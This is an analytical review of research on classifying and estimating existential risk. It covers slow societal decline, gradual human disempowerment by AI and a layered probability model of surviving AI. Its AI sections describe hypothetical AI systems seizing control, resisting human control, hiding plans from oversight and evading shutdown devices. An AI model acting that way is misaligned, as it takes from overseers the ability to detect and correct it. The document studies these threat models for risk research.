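General preparation may be least useful against the worst threats. Suppose there are two unforeseen dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The first ruins harvests and, if it happens, has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. The second is an enemy that hunts down survivors, and its chance of killing everyone is 90 per cent. Together they add about 0.92 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If food stores and shelters halved the extinction risk from the first and did nothing about the second, the total would fall to 0.91. Most of the people they saved would be victims of a disaster that humanity would probably have survived anyway.

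This is a good reason to doubt that resilience alone would greatly reduce existential risk. It is a weaker argument against food stores, which could save billions of lives in a catastrophe that some people would survive even without them. The objection also does not apply to all general measures. Better cooperation between governments might help them stop the enemy before it became powerful, even though shelters would not help afterwards.

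Resilience, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define it, also protects only against extinction. A permanent worldwide tyranny could leave everyone alive and well fed, and strong central institutions created for emergencies might make such a tyranny easier to impose. Bostrom's Shrieks therefore need separate attention.

The other main objection is that work on a known risk may achieve more for the same money. Astronomers can find an asteroid, calculate its path and tell engineers how far they would have to move it. Nobody can measure how much a general programme has reduced the risk from unforeseen dangers, although smaller disasters can show whether its food stores and communications work.

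Suppose a billion dollars could halve a known risk of 0.2 per cent, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Spending the money instead on general preparation against a total risk of 5 per cent would do more good if it reduced that total by more than one fiftieth. There may be no evidence that general preparation can do this, even though reducing every risk by a fiftieth sounds easier than halving one.

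Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar should go to specific risks, groups of risks or underlying risk factors. Measures against a group of risks may be a reasonable compromise. For example, restricting access to dangerous information could prevent many kinds of malicious attack, including some that nobody has thought of. Planners would need to recognise which information was dangerous, but they would not need to know which critical system the attackers planned to target.

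## Slow catastrophes: "boring apocalypses" and accumulative risk

Emergency preparation usually assumes that somebody will notice when a disaster begins. Food stores and shelters are of little use if conditions get slightly worse every year, with no obvious moment to open them. Liu, Lauta and Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018) that research on existential risk has neglected declines of this kind. In their view, it has concentrated on single events that could destroy humanity quickly, such as a nuclear war, although slower and more complex routes could lead to the same end and may be more probable.

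*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review that began with 3,437 documents, gives a similar history of the field. It describes early work as assessing large hazards one at a time, with Ord's *The Precipice* as one of the clearest examples. Critics have since argued for studying society's weaknesses as well.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

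Liu and colleagues borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in human society, and the exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings can collapse (vulnerability). Multiplying the three factors is only schematic, since nobody has units for them, but it shows that a small hazard can do as much harm as a large one if society is vulnerable enough.

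Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them.

| Type | Origin | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human, in this universe | Needing food, water and air almost without interruption |
| Passive | Failing to act | No defence against asteroids; no effective global institutions for a crisis |
| Active | Acting carelessly | Growing the same few crops everywhere; using the same flawed computer chips worldwide |
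| Intentional | Keeping a weakness on purpose | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a fallible warning; software flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret for their own use |

Liu and colleagues sort exposures in the same way. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues point out that people often live with danger for reasons that no list of hazards would reveal, and they don't blame the residents for returning.

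The borders between the categories are unclear, so nobody could add up probabilities across them. Artificial intelligence, for example, appears as both an intentional vulnerability and an indirect exposure, and electricity grids count as a vulnerability while energy markets count as an exposure. The scheme works better as a guide to action, because it helps separate problems lawmakers can do a great deal about, such as secret software flaws, from conditions they can't change, such as the need for air.

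Many of these weaknesses also don't involve a slow process. A disease could, within a season or two, destroy a crop that everyone depends on. The paper argues that lists of hazards leave out both weaknesses and gradual processes, but its tables illustrate the first omission much better than the second.

### Can safety work make things worse?

Liu and colleagues claim that concentrating on direct hazards may make humanity more susceptible to indirect ones, and they suggest two ways this could happen. First, governments might adopt a simple technical remedy, such as faster vaccine production, and feel excused from harder reforms. Second, a protective technology might create new dangers. AI surveillance that caught someone engineering a plague could also help a dictator find opponents, and it could reveal the hidden nuclear weapons on which deterrence depends.

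Both mechanisms are plausible, but the paper gives no case in which work on a hazard left humanity more fragile overall. Its examples better support the milder claim that such work can leave other routes to disaster open. Liu and colleagues write that preventing a nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if ecosystems collapsed a few decades later. Preventing the war would still be an achievement, because it would avert a separate disaster. They also accept that trying to repair vulnerabilities can create new risks, so their own remedies could backfire in the same way.

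### Years of damage, then a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual route in more detail. Under her decisive hypothesis, AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She quotes Ord, who uses "catastrophe" only for a single decisive event, not for a combination of events that is bad in sum. Taken strictly, this definition excludes a gradual decline from his table, however badly it ends.

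Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Five kinds of damage develop side by side:

1. Fake images and personalised propaganda pollute public debate until rational discussion is nearly impossible.
2. Criminals break into networked household devices, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs, and people can no longer tell which messages and records are genuine.
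3. Governments expand surveillance, and citizens lose trust in them and begin to censor themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into rival blocs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of all wealth.
5. Constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling erode basic rights.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

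The ending is sudden, so a conventional list could include it under "cyberattack", but the list would not explain why this attack was fatal. If an attack of this size has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given decade, and would cause permanent collapse in a sturdy society one time in 100,000, the risk of collapse from such an attack in that decade is one in a million. If a fragile society would collapse one time in 100, the risk is one in a thousand. An analyst who studied only the hackers would miss this thousandfold increase.

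### A decline without a final blow

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that needs no triggering event. It first explains why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on people. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. Beliefs and customs need people to pass them on, so a culture that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

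If machines could do nearly all human work better and more cheaply, the economy, the state and culture would no longer depend on people, even if no person or machine had planned it. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI systems could also create and spread ideas among themselves, including ideas that harmed people.

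Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

People would presumably notice and try to stop this, for instance by using the state to protect their economic position. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further automation. Meanwhile, fewer people would train for work they expected machines to take over, which would make the machines more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and might end in extinction. The argument depends heavily on how completely machines can replace people.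 If some essential work still required humans, those who did it would keep some bargaining power.

### Slow decline in Bostrom's categories

Of Bostrom's four categories, Whimpers sound most like a slow decline, but they happen only to a civilisation that has already become posthuman. A decline that began today would belong in one of the other categories, depending on how it ended.

| How the decline ends | 2002 categories | 2013 categories |
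|---|---|---|
| Society weakens for years, then a sudden collapse kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction |
| People gradually die out before reaching technological maturity | None | Human extinction |
| People survive but never advance again | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
| Machines reach technological maturity and people lose all influence | Shriek, if the machines count as posthuman | Flawed realization |

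Every row fits somewhere in the 2013 scheme, but neither scheme helps anyone living through the decline, because both sort by outcome and people could not tell which category they were in until the end. "Bang" would also be a misleading name for the first row, since it describes the last few weeks and leaves out the decades in which someone could have intervened. Classifying scenarios by the critical system that fails would be more useful, provided that analysts counted institutions and public trust as critical systems.

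### Why slow risks resist estimates

Forecasters need an event that either happens by a certain date or does not. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If deaths not offset by births shrank the population by 1 per cent a year, about a quarter of humanity would be gone after thirty years. But no five-year period would have seen a loss of even 5 per cent, so the decline would not count as a catastrophe. At that rate, the population would take about 1,400 years to fall from 8 billion to 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction.

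Interacting causes are harder to deal with than awkward definitions. Say that distrust of governments and a fragile food supply each have a 50 per cent chance of developing, independently of each other. Either one alone leads to permanent collapse 1 per cent of the time, but the two together do so 20 per cent of the time. The total risk is

0.25 × 1% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.5%

Preventing the distrust would reduce the total from 5.5 to 0.5 per cent, and so would securing the food supply. If a table gave each its own row and credited it with the full 5 percentage points, the rows would add up to more than the total.

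Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, describe such interactions by picturing the world as a ball in a valley. If a hazard gives the ball a small push, it rolls back, but a hard enough push sends it over the ridge into a worse valley. They call this runaway movement amplification, because the damage becomes much larger than the original push would suggest. Vulnerability covers how shallow the first valley is and how bad the second one is. They also include latent risk, which has no effect until conditions change. For example, survivors of a collapse might find no easily reached coal or oil left, a possibility Bostrom also raised.

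According to Arnscheidt and colleagues, the world has become more vulnerable because its parts are more connected, less diverse and more dependent on complicated technology. The same trends often make ordinary years better. The researchers cite a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do. An analyst who counted fallen ladders would see fewer falls, even though all the ladders could now fall at once. The framework gives no probabilities, and the researchers concede that it can still work poorly for hazards that move slowly or trigger one another.

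People also disagree about how bad a decline must be to count. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" partly because using it means judging which outcomes are about as bad as extinction. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical threshold for later work. Kulveit and colleagues would count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody became poorer. Two forecasters who both see a 40 per cent chance of a rich but powerless humanity could therefore report existential risks of 40 per cent and zero.

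### The case against a separate category

Slow harms give people time to change course. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both model only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have done more recently over AI. He also doubts that the decline would be uniform, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate technology differently.

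The historical examples are better evidence that resistance is likely than that it will succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he does not predict a happy ending. His "social singularity" is an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues could add that strikes work because employers need workers. If they are right, people have the most power to change course early, when the harm is still small and easy to ignore.

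Climate change gives some support to both sides, because people wasted much of a long warning but did eventually respond. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe how fossil fuel companies misled the public for decades while governments subsidised their products. But by 2024 Ord thought the danger had fallen, partly because of lower emissions.

A more practical complaint is that a category for slow risks could cover every social problem. Liu and colleagues' examples include greeting customs that spread disease, high birth rates and urbanisation. They hope their scheme will raise ordinary political questions to the level of existential risk, but if nearly every problem qualifies, the category can't help anyone decide which to address first.

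Giving slow risks an entry of their own does not solve this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes "gradual loss of control" by six features. The risk is unintentional and non-linear and involves many agents, but the other three features, including the AI's competence, are marked only as "variable". *Gradual Disempowerment* is more useful because it sets out the steps that would lead to a permanent loss, so a critic can say which one would fail.

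Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but most of the disruption passed, so it does little to show that the damage would last. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that oppressive systems of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Machines could remove that limit, though nobody has yet been able to observe whether they would.

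### Telling a lasting decline from a recoverable one

Measuring whether people are losing the means to reverse a decline would reveal more about whether it is an existential catastrophe than tracking falling incomes or growing distrust, because a recoverable crisis would begin with those too. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose economic and political power together. Evidence against this would be wages falling far below 60 per cent of output while voters could still obtain a generous share of the proceeds. The prediction would gain support if elections continued but no longer changed how governments taxed or spent.

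Rising wages during automation would be weak evidence of safety. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

How long societies take to recover from shocks may be a better sign. In Arnscheidt's picture, a ball in a shallow valley should roll back more slowly after a push. If successive droughts of similar severity disrupted the food supply for one year, then three, then eight, the system would probably be losing its ability to recover, even though it had recovered every time. But large shocks are rare and seldom alike, and Kasirzadeh lists finding reliable warning signals as an open problem.

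It also matters whether the decline is happening everywhere. A country with working institutions and its own crop varieties could help others rebuild, so the regional differences that Jedlička emphasises are evidence that recovery is possible. A decline that left no such country would be much more worrying.

Finally, researchers can ask whether anything irreplaceable has been lost. An arrangement can be hard to change without being permanent. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War, and a standard gauge later replaced them. Laws and public trust can also recover, but an extinct species cannot, and new coal takes millions of years to form. Arnscheidt and colleagues stress that any reasoning about the world after a collapse is speculative, but engineers could test part of it now by working out whether a small society could make steel and fertiliser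 without coal, oil or gas.

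## "AI Survival Stories": from a classification to a probability

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the ways humanity could survive the development of AI, whereas most classifications of existential risk sort the ways things could go wrong. The three philosophers built their categories to calculate a probability, so their paper is a good test of whether a classification can support an estimate without a separate entry for the unforeseen. Some of the replies date from 2025 because an earlier version was already in circulation.

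### Two premises and four ways out

The argument that AI threatens humanity has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both are true, AI will destroy humanity, so at least one must be false in any future where it does not. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world that AI governs while leaving people free in their personal lives. The period considered is a few thousand years.

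Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", each a way for one of the premises to fail.

| Story | Premise that fails | What saves humanity | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 1 | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, and a great deal of talent and money goes into improving it |
| Cultural plateau | 1 | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone |
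| Alignment | 2 | The goals of AI systems give them no reason to destroy humanity | AI systems and people would compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | 2 | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard is fallible, and small risks build up over time |

Some critics expect a technical plateau because they doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing, or that larger language models will learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems might speed up their own improvement. Even without a superintelligence, millions of systems at roughly human level could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and its weapons. A shortage of human-written training data might delay progress for decades, but the paper considers a period of millennia.

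A ban would have to last just as long. Governments do not agree that AI is an existential threat, they want its benefits, and any country that stopped alone would still face the risks its rivals created. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might change this, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. But they also note that governments have not systematically banned the devices that cause air pollution, which kills about 7 million people a year, and that no accident has held back a technology for a thousand years.

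Alignment is a weaker condition than it sounds, since a system that cared only about mathematics might leave people alone. But companies want AI workers that will promote their interests against those of rivals, and almost any system could use more resources and might resist human control. Developers would have no use for a system that ignored humanity, so they would go on to build others. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflict need not lead to destruction, because countries also have clashing goals and seek power without destroying one another. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that countries deter each other partly because they are similarly strong, and that people may have no way to deter a superintelligence.

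Oversight would depend on fallible things such as human supervisors and shutdown switches. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of other years, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing within a century and a 95 per cent chance within 3,000 years. Better safety tools might keep lowering the annual risk, but Cappelen and colleagues expect AI capabilities to sometimes advance faster than the tools, and think developers would use any extra margin of safety to build more powerful systems.

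### The calculation

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, all of which must fail before AI destroys humanity:

P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here t is the chance of a technical plateau, c the chance of a ban if there is no technical plateau, a the chance of alignment if there is neither, and o the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed. "AI Survival Stories" tries out the estimates of five imaginary people.

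| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Suppose Svarc persuades the moderate optimist to raise the chance of alignment from 50 to 80 per cent. The chance of destruction then falls from 6.25 to 2.5 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance of alignment, the chance of destruction would be about 0.6 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance of alignment, it would be 11.25 per cent. One disputed input can therefore change the result by a factor of 18 while the other three stay the same.

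The result is most sensitive to inputs close to 100 per cent. Raising an input from 10 to 15 per cent lowers the chance of destruction by only about a twentieth, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent halves that chance. Hardly anyone could say whether they were 90 or 95 per cent sure that a ban would last for thousands of years.

Two of the paper's figures are wrong. Someone who puts every story between 5 and 25 per cent should get a chance of destruction between 32 and 81 per cent, not between 24 and 81. The paper also says that the strong optimist rates survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but it is the pessimist who rates destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99 per cent and the pessimist at 34 per cent, a difference of a factor of about three.

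Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%", and that only an unreasonably confident optimist could avoid this conclusion. They calculate that someone who thinks a plateau of either kind is 80 per cent likely still needs a 75 per cent chance of survival through alignment or oversight to bring the chance of destruction down to 5 per cent. Giving each of those two layers a 50 per cent chance of success is enough to meet that requirement. Four layers of 53 per cent would also bring the chance of destruction below 5 per cent, so a person only slightly more hopeful than the moderate optimist can avoid the conclusion. The case for 5 per cent therefore depends on the challenges to each story rather than on the arithmetic.

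Layers of 44 per cent each would produce Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, though his estimate covers only a century.

### What denying a premise covers

The two premises cover every possibility, much like Bostrom's yes-or-no questions of 2013. AI either becomes extremely powerful or does not, and if it does, it either destroys humanity or does not. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave open how the destruction would happen, because the calculation does not require it. If an AI system used a weapon that no one has imagined, the calculation would include that case as a failure of all four layers. An analyst adding up named disasters would miss it unless the list had a catch-all category.

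The four stories are less complete than the premises. AI might stop improving because investors lost interest, which is neither a scientific barrier nor a ban. Cappelen and colleagues let readers count this as whichever plateau they prefer. Cappelen and colleagues are just as flexible about the second premise, and would call a rescue of humanity by God or aliens a very special case of oversight. They also classify a stalemate between hostile AI systems as oversight, and people merging with AI as a special case of alignment.

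Oversight was supposed to mean that people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Once it also includes rescue by aliens, it becomes an unlabelled catch-all, which may be worse than an entry called "other". A person judging the chance of oversight will probably think of supervisors and shutdown switches and give too little weight to the rest, as doctors did with appendicitis when it fell under "none of the above".

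Overlooking a way to survive makes the future look more dangerous, whereas overlooking an entry in a list of disasters usually makes it look safer. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, similarly argues that survival stories give an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, while the traditional method of estimating it gives a lower bound, and he recommends using both. His main example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of which might be aligned with human values and restrain the others.

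Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth story. The original paper also allowed for an entry called "other survival stories". If u is the chance that one of these saves humanity after the named stories have failed, the estimated chance of destruction must be multiplied by (1 − u). For the moderate optimist, a u of 10 per cent lowers that chance from 6.25 to 5.6 per cent, and a u of 50 per cent lowers it to 3.1 per cent. Estimating u poses the same problem as filling in Ord's row for unforeseen risks.

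Cappelen and colleagues doubt that u is large. They compare the task to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying away, and any other reason would be surprising. But people know this because they have seen many guests miss parties, whereas nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives extremely powerful AI.

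The figure is also an upper bound only if the inputs are not too optimistic. Someone who gives alignment a 50 per cent chance of success because they have overlooked a reason it might fail will get a figure that is too low. The method does not need an entry for an unforeseen cause of disaster, but whoever supplies the inputs still has to guess how likely one is.

### How the layers affect one another

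Each input must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed, which can change the estimate a great deal. For oversight, the calculation needs the chance that it would work against systems that people have already failed to align, rather than its average success across all the AI systems people might build. The misaligned systems might be much better at hiding their plans. If oversight would work half the time on average but stop only 20 per cent of these systems, the moderate optimist's chance of destruction is 10 per cent rather than 6.25.

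Cappelen and colleagues give a hypothetical example of another connection between layers. In 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system evades the device and destroys humanity. They conclude only that supporters of a ban should be ready to press for one when an accident occurs, not that people should let accidents happen. Suppose that better safety tools raise the moderate optimist's chance of oversight from 50 to 60 per cent but, by preventing accidents, lower the chance of a ban from 50 to 40 per cent. The chance of destruction then falls only from 6.25 to 6 per cent.

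A person with no opinion about any of the layers might seem entitled to put each at 50 per cent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that because of the way the layers are related, indifference leads to a higher probability of destruction than one might first suggest. There is also more than one way to be indifferent:

| What the person treats as equally likely | Chance of destruction |
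|---|---|
| Success and failure of each of the four stories | 6.25% |
| Five outcomes: each of the four stories, and destruction | 20% |
| Truth and falsehood of each of the two premises | 25% |
| Success and failure of each of five stories, including Dung's | 3.1% |

The person knows the same amount about AI in every row. The estimates differ only because the classification divides the possibilities differently, so a writer could lower the estimate just by describing more ways to survive and inviting readers to give each an even chance.

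### Disasters outside the argument

Denying a premise covers every way of avoiding destruction by AI, including being destroyed by something else first. A nuclear war or plague, for example, might destroy humanity before AI became extremely powerful, which would make the first premise false. Cappelen and colleagues suggest taking the probability of such disasters out of the survival stories. If there is a 10 per cent chance that something else destroys humanity first, and the moderate optimist's inputs apply to the remaining 90 per cent, the chance of destruction by AI is about 5.6 per cent and the total chance of destruction is about 15.6 per cent. The 10 per cent, including any catch-all, has to come from another source, such as Ord's table.

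The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a different difficulty, drawing on Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. A technical plateau might not save humanity if modest AI systems used everywhere could gradually weaken society until it collapsed. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems which caused extinction over several centuries would count as powerful enough, so there would have been no technical plateau in their sense.

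This keeps the categories exhaustive but changes what t means. A technical plateau now has to rule out any AI that could ruin humanity slowly, including systems not much better than today's. If that change lowered the moderate optimist's t from 50 to 20 per cent, the chance of destruction would rise to 10 per cent. Vredenburgh also objects that the paper's definition of existential risk leaves out a future in which people survive and remain free but are permanently miserable. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge the omission.

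### Dividing AI disasters by who is responsible

Other researchers have tried to cover every case by asking who causes the harm. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) presents six types of societal harm from AI as "an exhaustive decision tree". It separates harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible from harms that depend on what a technology's creators intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists *TASRA*'s six types as diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation.

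*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It divides them into five pathways according to who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. Critch and Tsimerman call it tautological that humanity must prevent all five to survive.

An unforeseen disaster that nobody intended would count as unintended killing, a category about as vague as "something unforeseen". The probabilities of the pathways would also be hard to add up, because the pathways can overlap. If a government ordered an attack and its AI system adopted the same aim, both would have intended it. The two schemes are more useful for deciding what to do than for estimating probabilities. For example, laws against criminals will not help when responsibility is spread over hundreds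 of companies.

Humanity needs only one of the four survival stories to come true, but it has to block all five pathways. If each survival story is 90 per cent likely to succeed, the chance of destruction is 1 in 10,000. If people are 90 per cent likely to block each pathway, independently of the others, the chance of failing to block at least one is 41 per cent. Nobody could consistently hold both views, but a person who saw only one of the classifications might not notice how much it had shaped their answer.

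### Do researchers agree on the categories?

No standard set of categories for AI catastrophes seems to exist yet. *Dimensional Characterization* surveys existing overviews, which sort the risks into anywhere from two categories to six or more, and judges their coverage and categories "fairly subjective", though this is one author's impression.

*Solving the Right Problem*, a more systematic review by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, is under way. It aims to collect the published threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and the frameworks researchers use to classify them. The team has registered its methods in advance and asked experts to suggest documents it has missed. According to the project's website, the team is still gathering candidate documents, and the site reports no findings about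 agreement.

If the review finds agreement, researchers can compare their estimates more easily. Agreement would do less to show that the categories are complete, because the review collects only dangers that somebody has already described. Disagreement might be more useful for finding omissions. If one group's threat models fit none of another group's categories, the second group would know that its list had at least one gap.

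## Wider searches and a named blank: hazard catalogues, horizon scans and Disease X

A team can go beyond comparing published categories by asking people from many fields about dangers that get little attention. Three large searches appeared in 2023 and 2024. In 2018, health planners had instead added an unknown disease to a list of known ones and asked what research could help against it.

### Three searches

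In *What could go wrong?*, Tähtinen, Toivonen and Rashidfarokhi (2024) tried to catalogue everything that might go badly wrong for a society. They looked at 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts and identified 153 possible crises: 34 political, 32 environmental, 31 technological, 25 social, cultural or medical, 23 economic and 8 legal. The crises range from uncontrolled AI to hyperinflation, an ageing population and a lack of broadband.

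In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster-risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of the 302 hazards in an existing catalogue could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses to select ten: volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, attacks on internet-connected devices, international armed conflict, and environmental damage from conflict.

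Dal Prá and colleagues (2024) ran a horizon scan, which is a structured search for threats that get little attention, usually done by a panel of experts. The 32 scientists who took part submitted 96 suggestions, and the final list contained the 15 that most of them considered most important.

### What each cut removes

The catalogue of 153 crises gives a lack of broadband and uncontrolled AI equal standing. One advantage of this approach is that even a rarely mentioned crisis can have its own entry. *What could go wrong?* summarises a 2020 study in which Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69 per cent of explicit mentions of existential risk, while AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes got little or no attention. Ranking dangers by how often documents mention them would repeat that imbalance.

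The catalogue is much less useful for estimating risk. If someone gave each of the 153 crises a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the chances would add up to 15.3 per cent, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6. That figure would depend on how many crises the catalogue lists rather than on anything known about them.

Stauffer and colleagues ranked hazards by the percentage of respondents who thought each one could escalate. International armed conflict scored 100 per cent, because all 26 respondents who judged it thought it could escalate. Flash floods scored 49 per cent, because 38 respondents thought they could escalate and 39 thought they could not. The scores don't measure how likely escalation is or how much harm it would do. A hazard that every expert thought had a slight chance of escalating would rank above one that a third of experts dismissed and the rest considered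 the greatest threat to humanity.

They also dropped every hazard with fewer than five responses. A rule like this makes good statistical sense, because a small group can easily be unanimous by chance. Even if only 55 per cent of all experts agreed about a hazard, five chosen at random would all say yes about one time in twenty. For 26 experts to be unanimous that often, about 89 per cent of all experts would have to agree. But a hazard may get few responses because few experts know anything about it, so the rule can remove the obscure dangers that a wide search should find.

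The ten results include harmful algal blooms but not asteroids, although the original catalogue covers near-Earth objects. Respondents also noticed that the catalogue had no entries for climate change or AI, which Stauffer and colleagues then discussed separately. A list of 302 hazards could omit both because it was sorted into types such as geological, biological and technological, while climate change and AI each affect many hazards at once, so adding more entries of the same sort might not have helped.

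Horizon scans can leave out a danger because it is too well known. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, 20 experts scored 81 issues from 1 to 1,000. They were supposed to give the lowest score to well-known issues, however harmful, and to obscure issues that were unlikely to do much harm. Anyone who treated the results as a list of the worst threats to wildlife would therefore overlook the most familiar ones.

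*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* combined plausibility, novelty and impact in a single score. Scoring for plausibility helps exclude wild speculation, but it can also exclude a correct idea that seems absurd under current science. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". A panel that included him would probably have given nuclear weapons a low score.

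The wording of a suggestion also affects its score. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* notes that a broad issue, such as the regulation of bioengineering, typically scores higher than a specific one because it includes many narrower issues. Dal Prá's panel had a similar difficulty comparing "state capacity deficits", which could affect almost anything a government does, with the failure of one method of cooling the planet. It is also hard to win majority support for a danger that only four of 32 scientists have the training to assess, even if those four are right.

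### New dangers or new combinations?

Most of the 15 results are familiar dangers or combinations of them. Avin's grid already included the rapid warming that would follow if artificial cooling stopped as one of its eight scenarios. "Supercharged surveillance states" resemble the repressive global regime on Bostrom's 2002 list. The NASA scientist Donald Kessler described another of the results in 1978, a chain reaction of satellite collisions that could make low orbits unusable.

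Other entries connect AI with nuclear weapons, AI with biological weapons, and environmental damage with authoritarian politics. Such combinations can be useful. A government could not learn what to change from separate entries for "AI" and "nuclear war", but the scan's combined entry describes faster decisions, less human oversight and new openings for cyberattacks. The idea of nuclear winter also connected two subjects that people had already studied. But the combinations make entries overlap, so the list is harder to use for estimates. For example, "declining epistemic robustness" and "collapse of the truth in the age of AI" describe largely the same problem.

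The scan's 15 results do not include mirror bacteria, although the warning about them came out the same year. The closest entry, on AI and bioengineering, is about designing proteins and viral vectors (viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells).

Stauffer and colleagues identify ten characteristics that hazards that could escalate tend to share, including exponential growth, global reach and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. They expect unknown hazards to have the same characteristics, so governments could prepare for the characteristics without an exhaustive list of hazards. A mirror bacterium fits the description quite well, because it would multiply, could spread across the world and might resist existing treatments.

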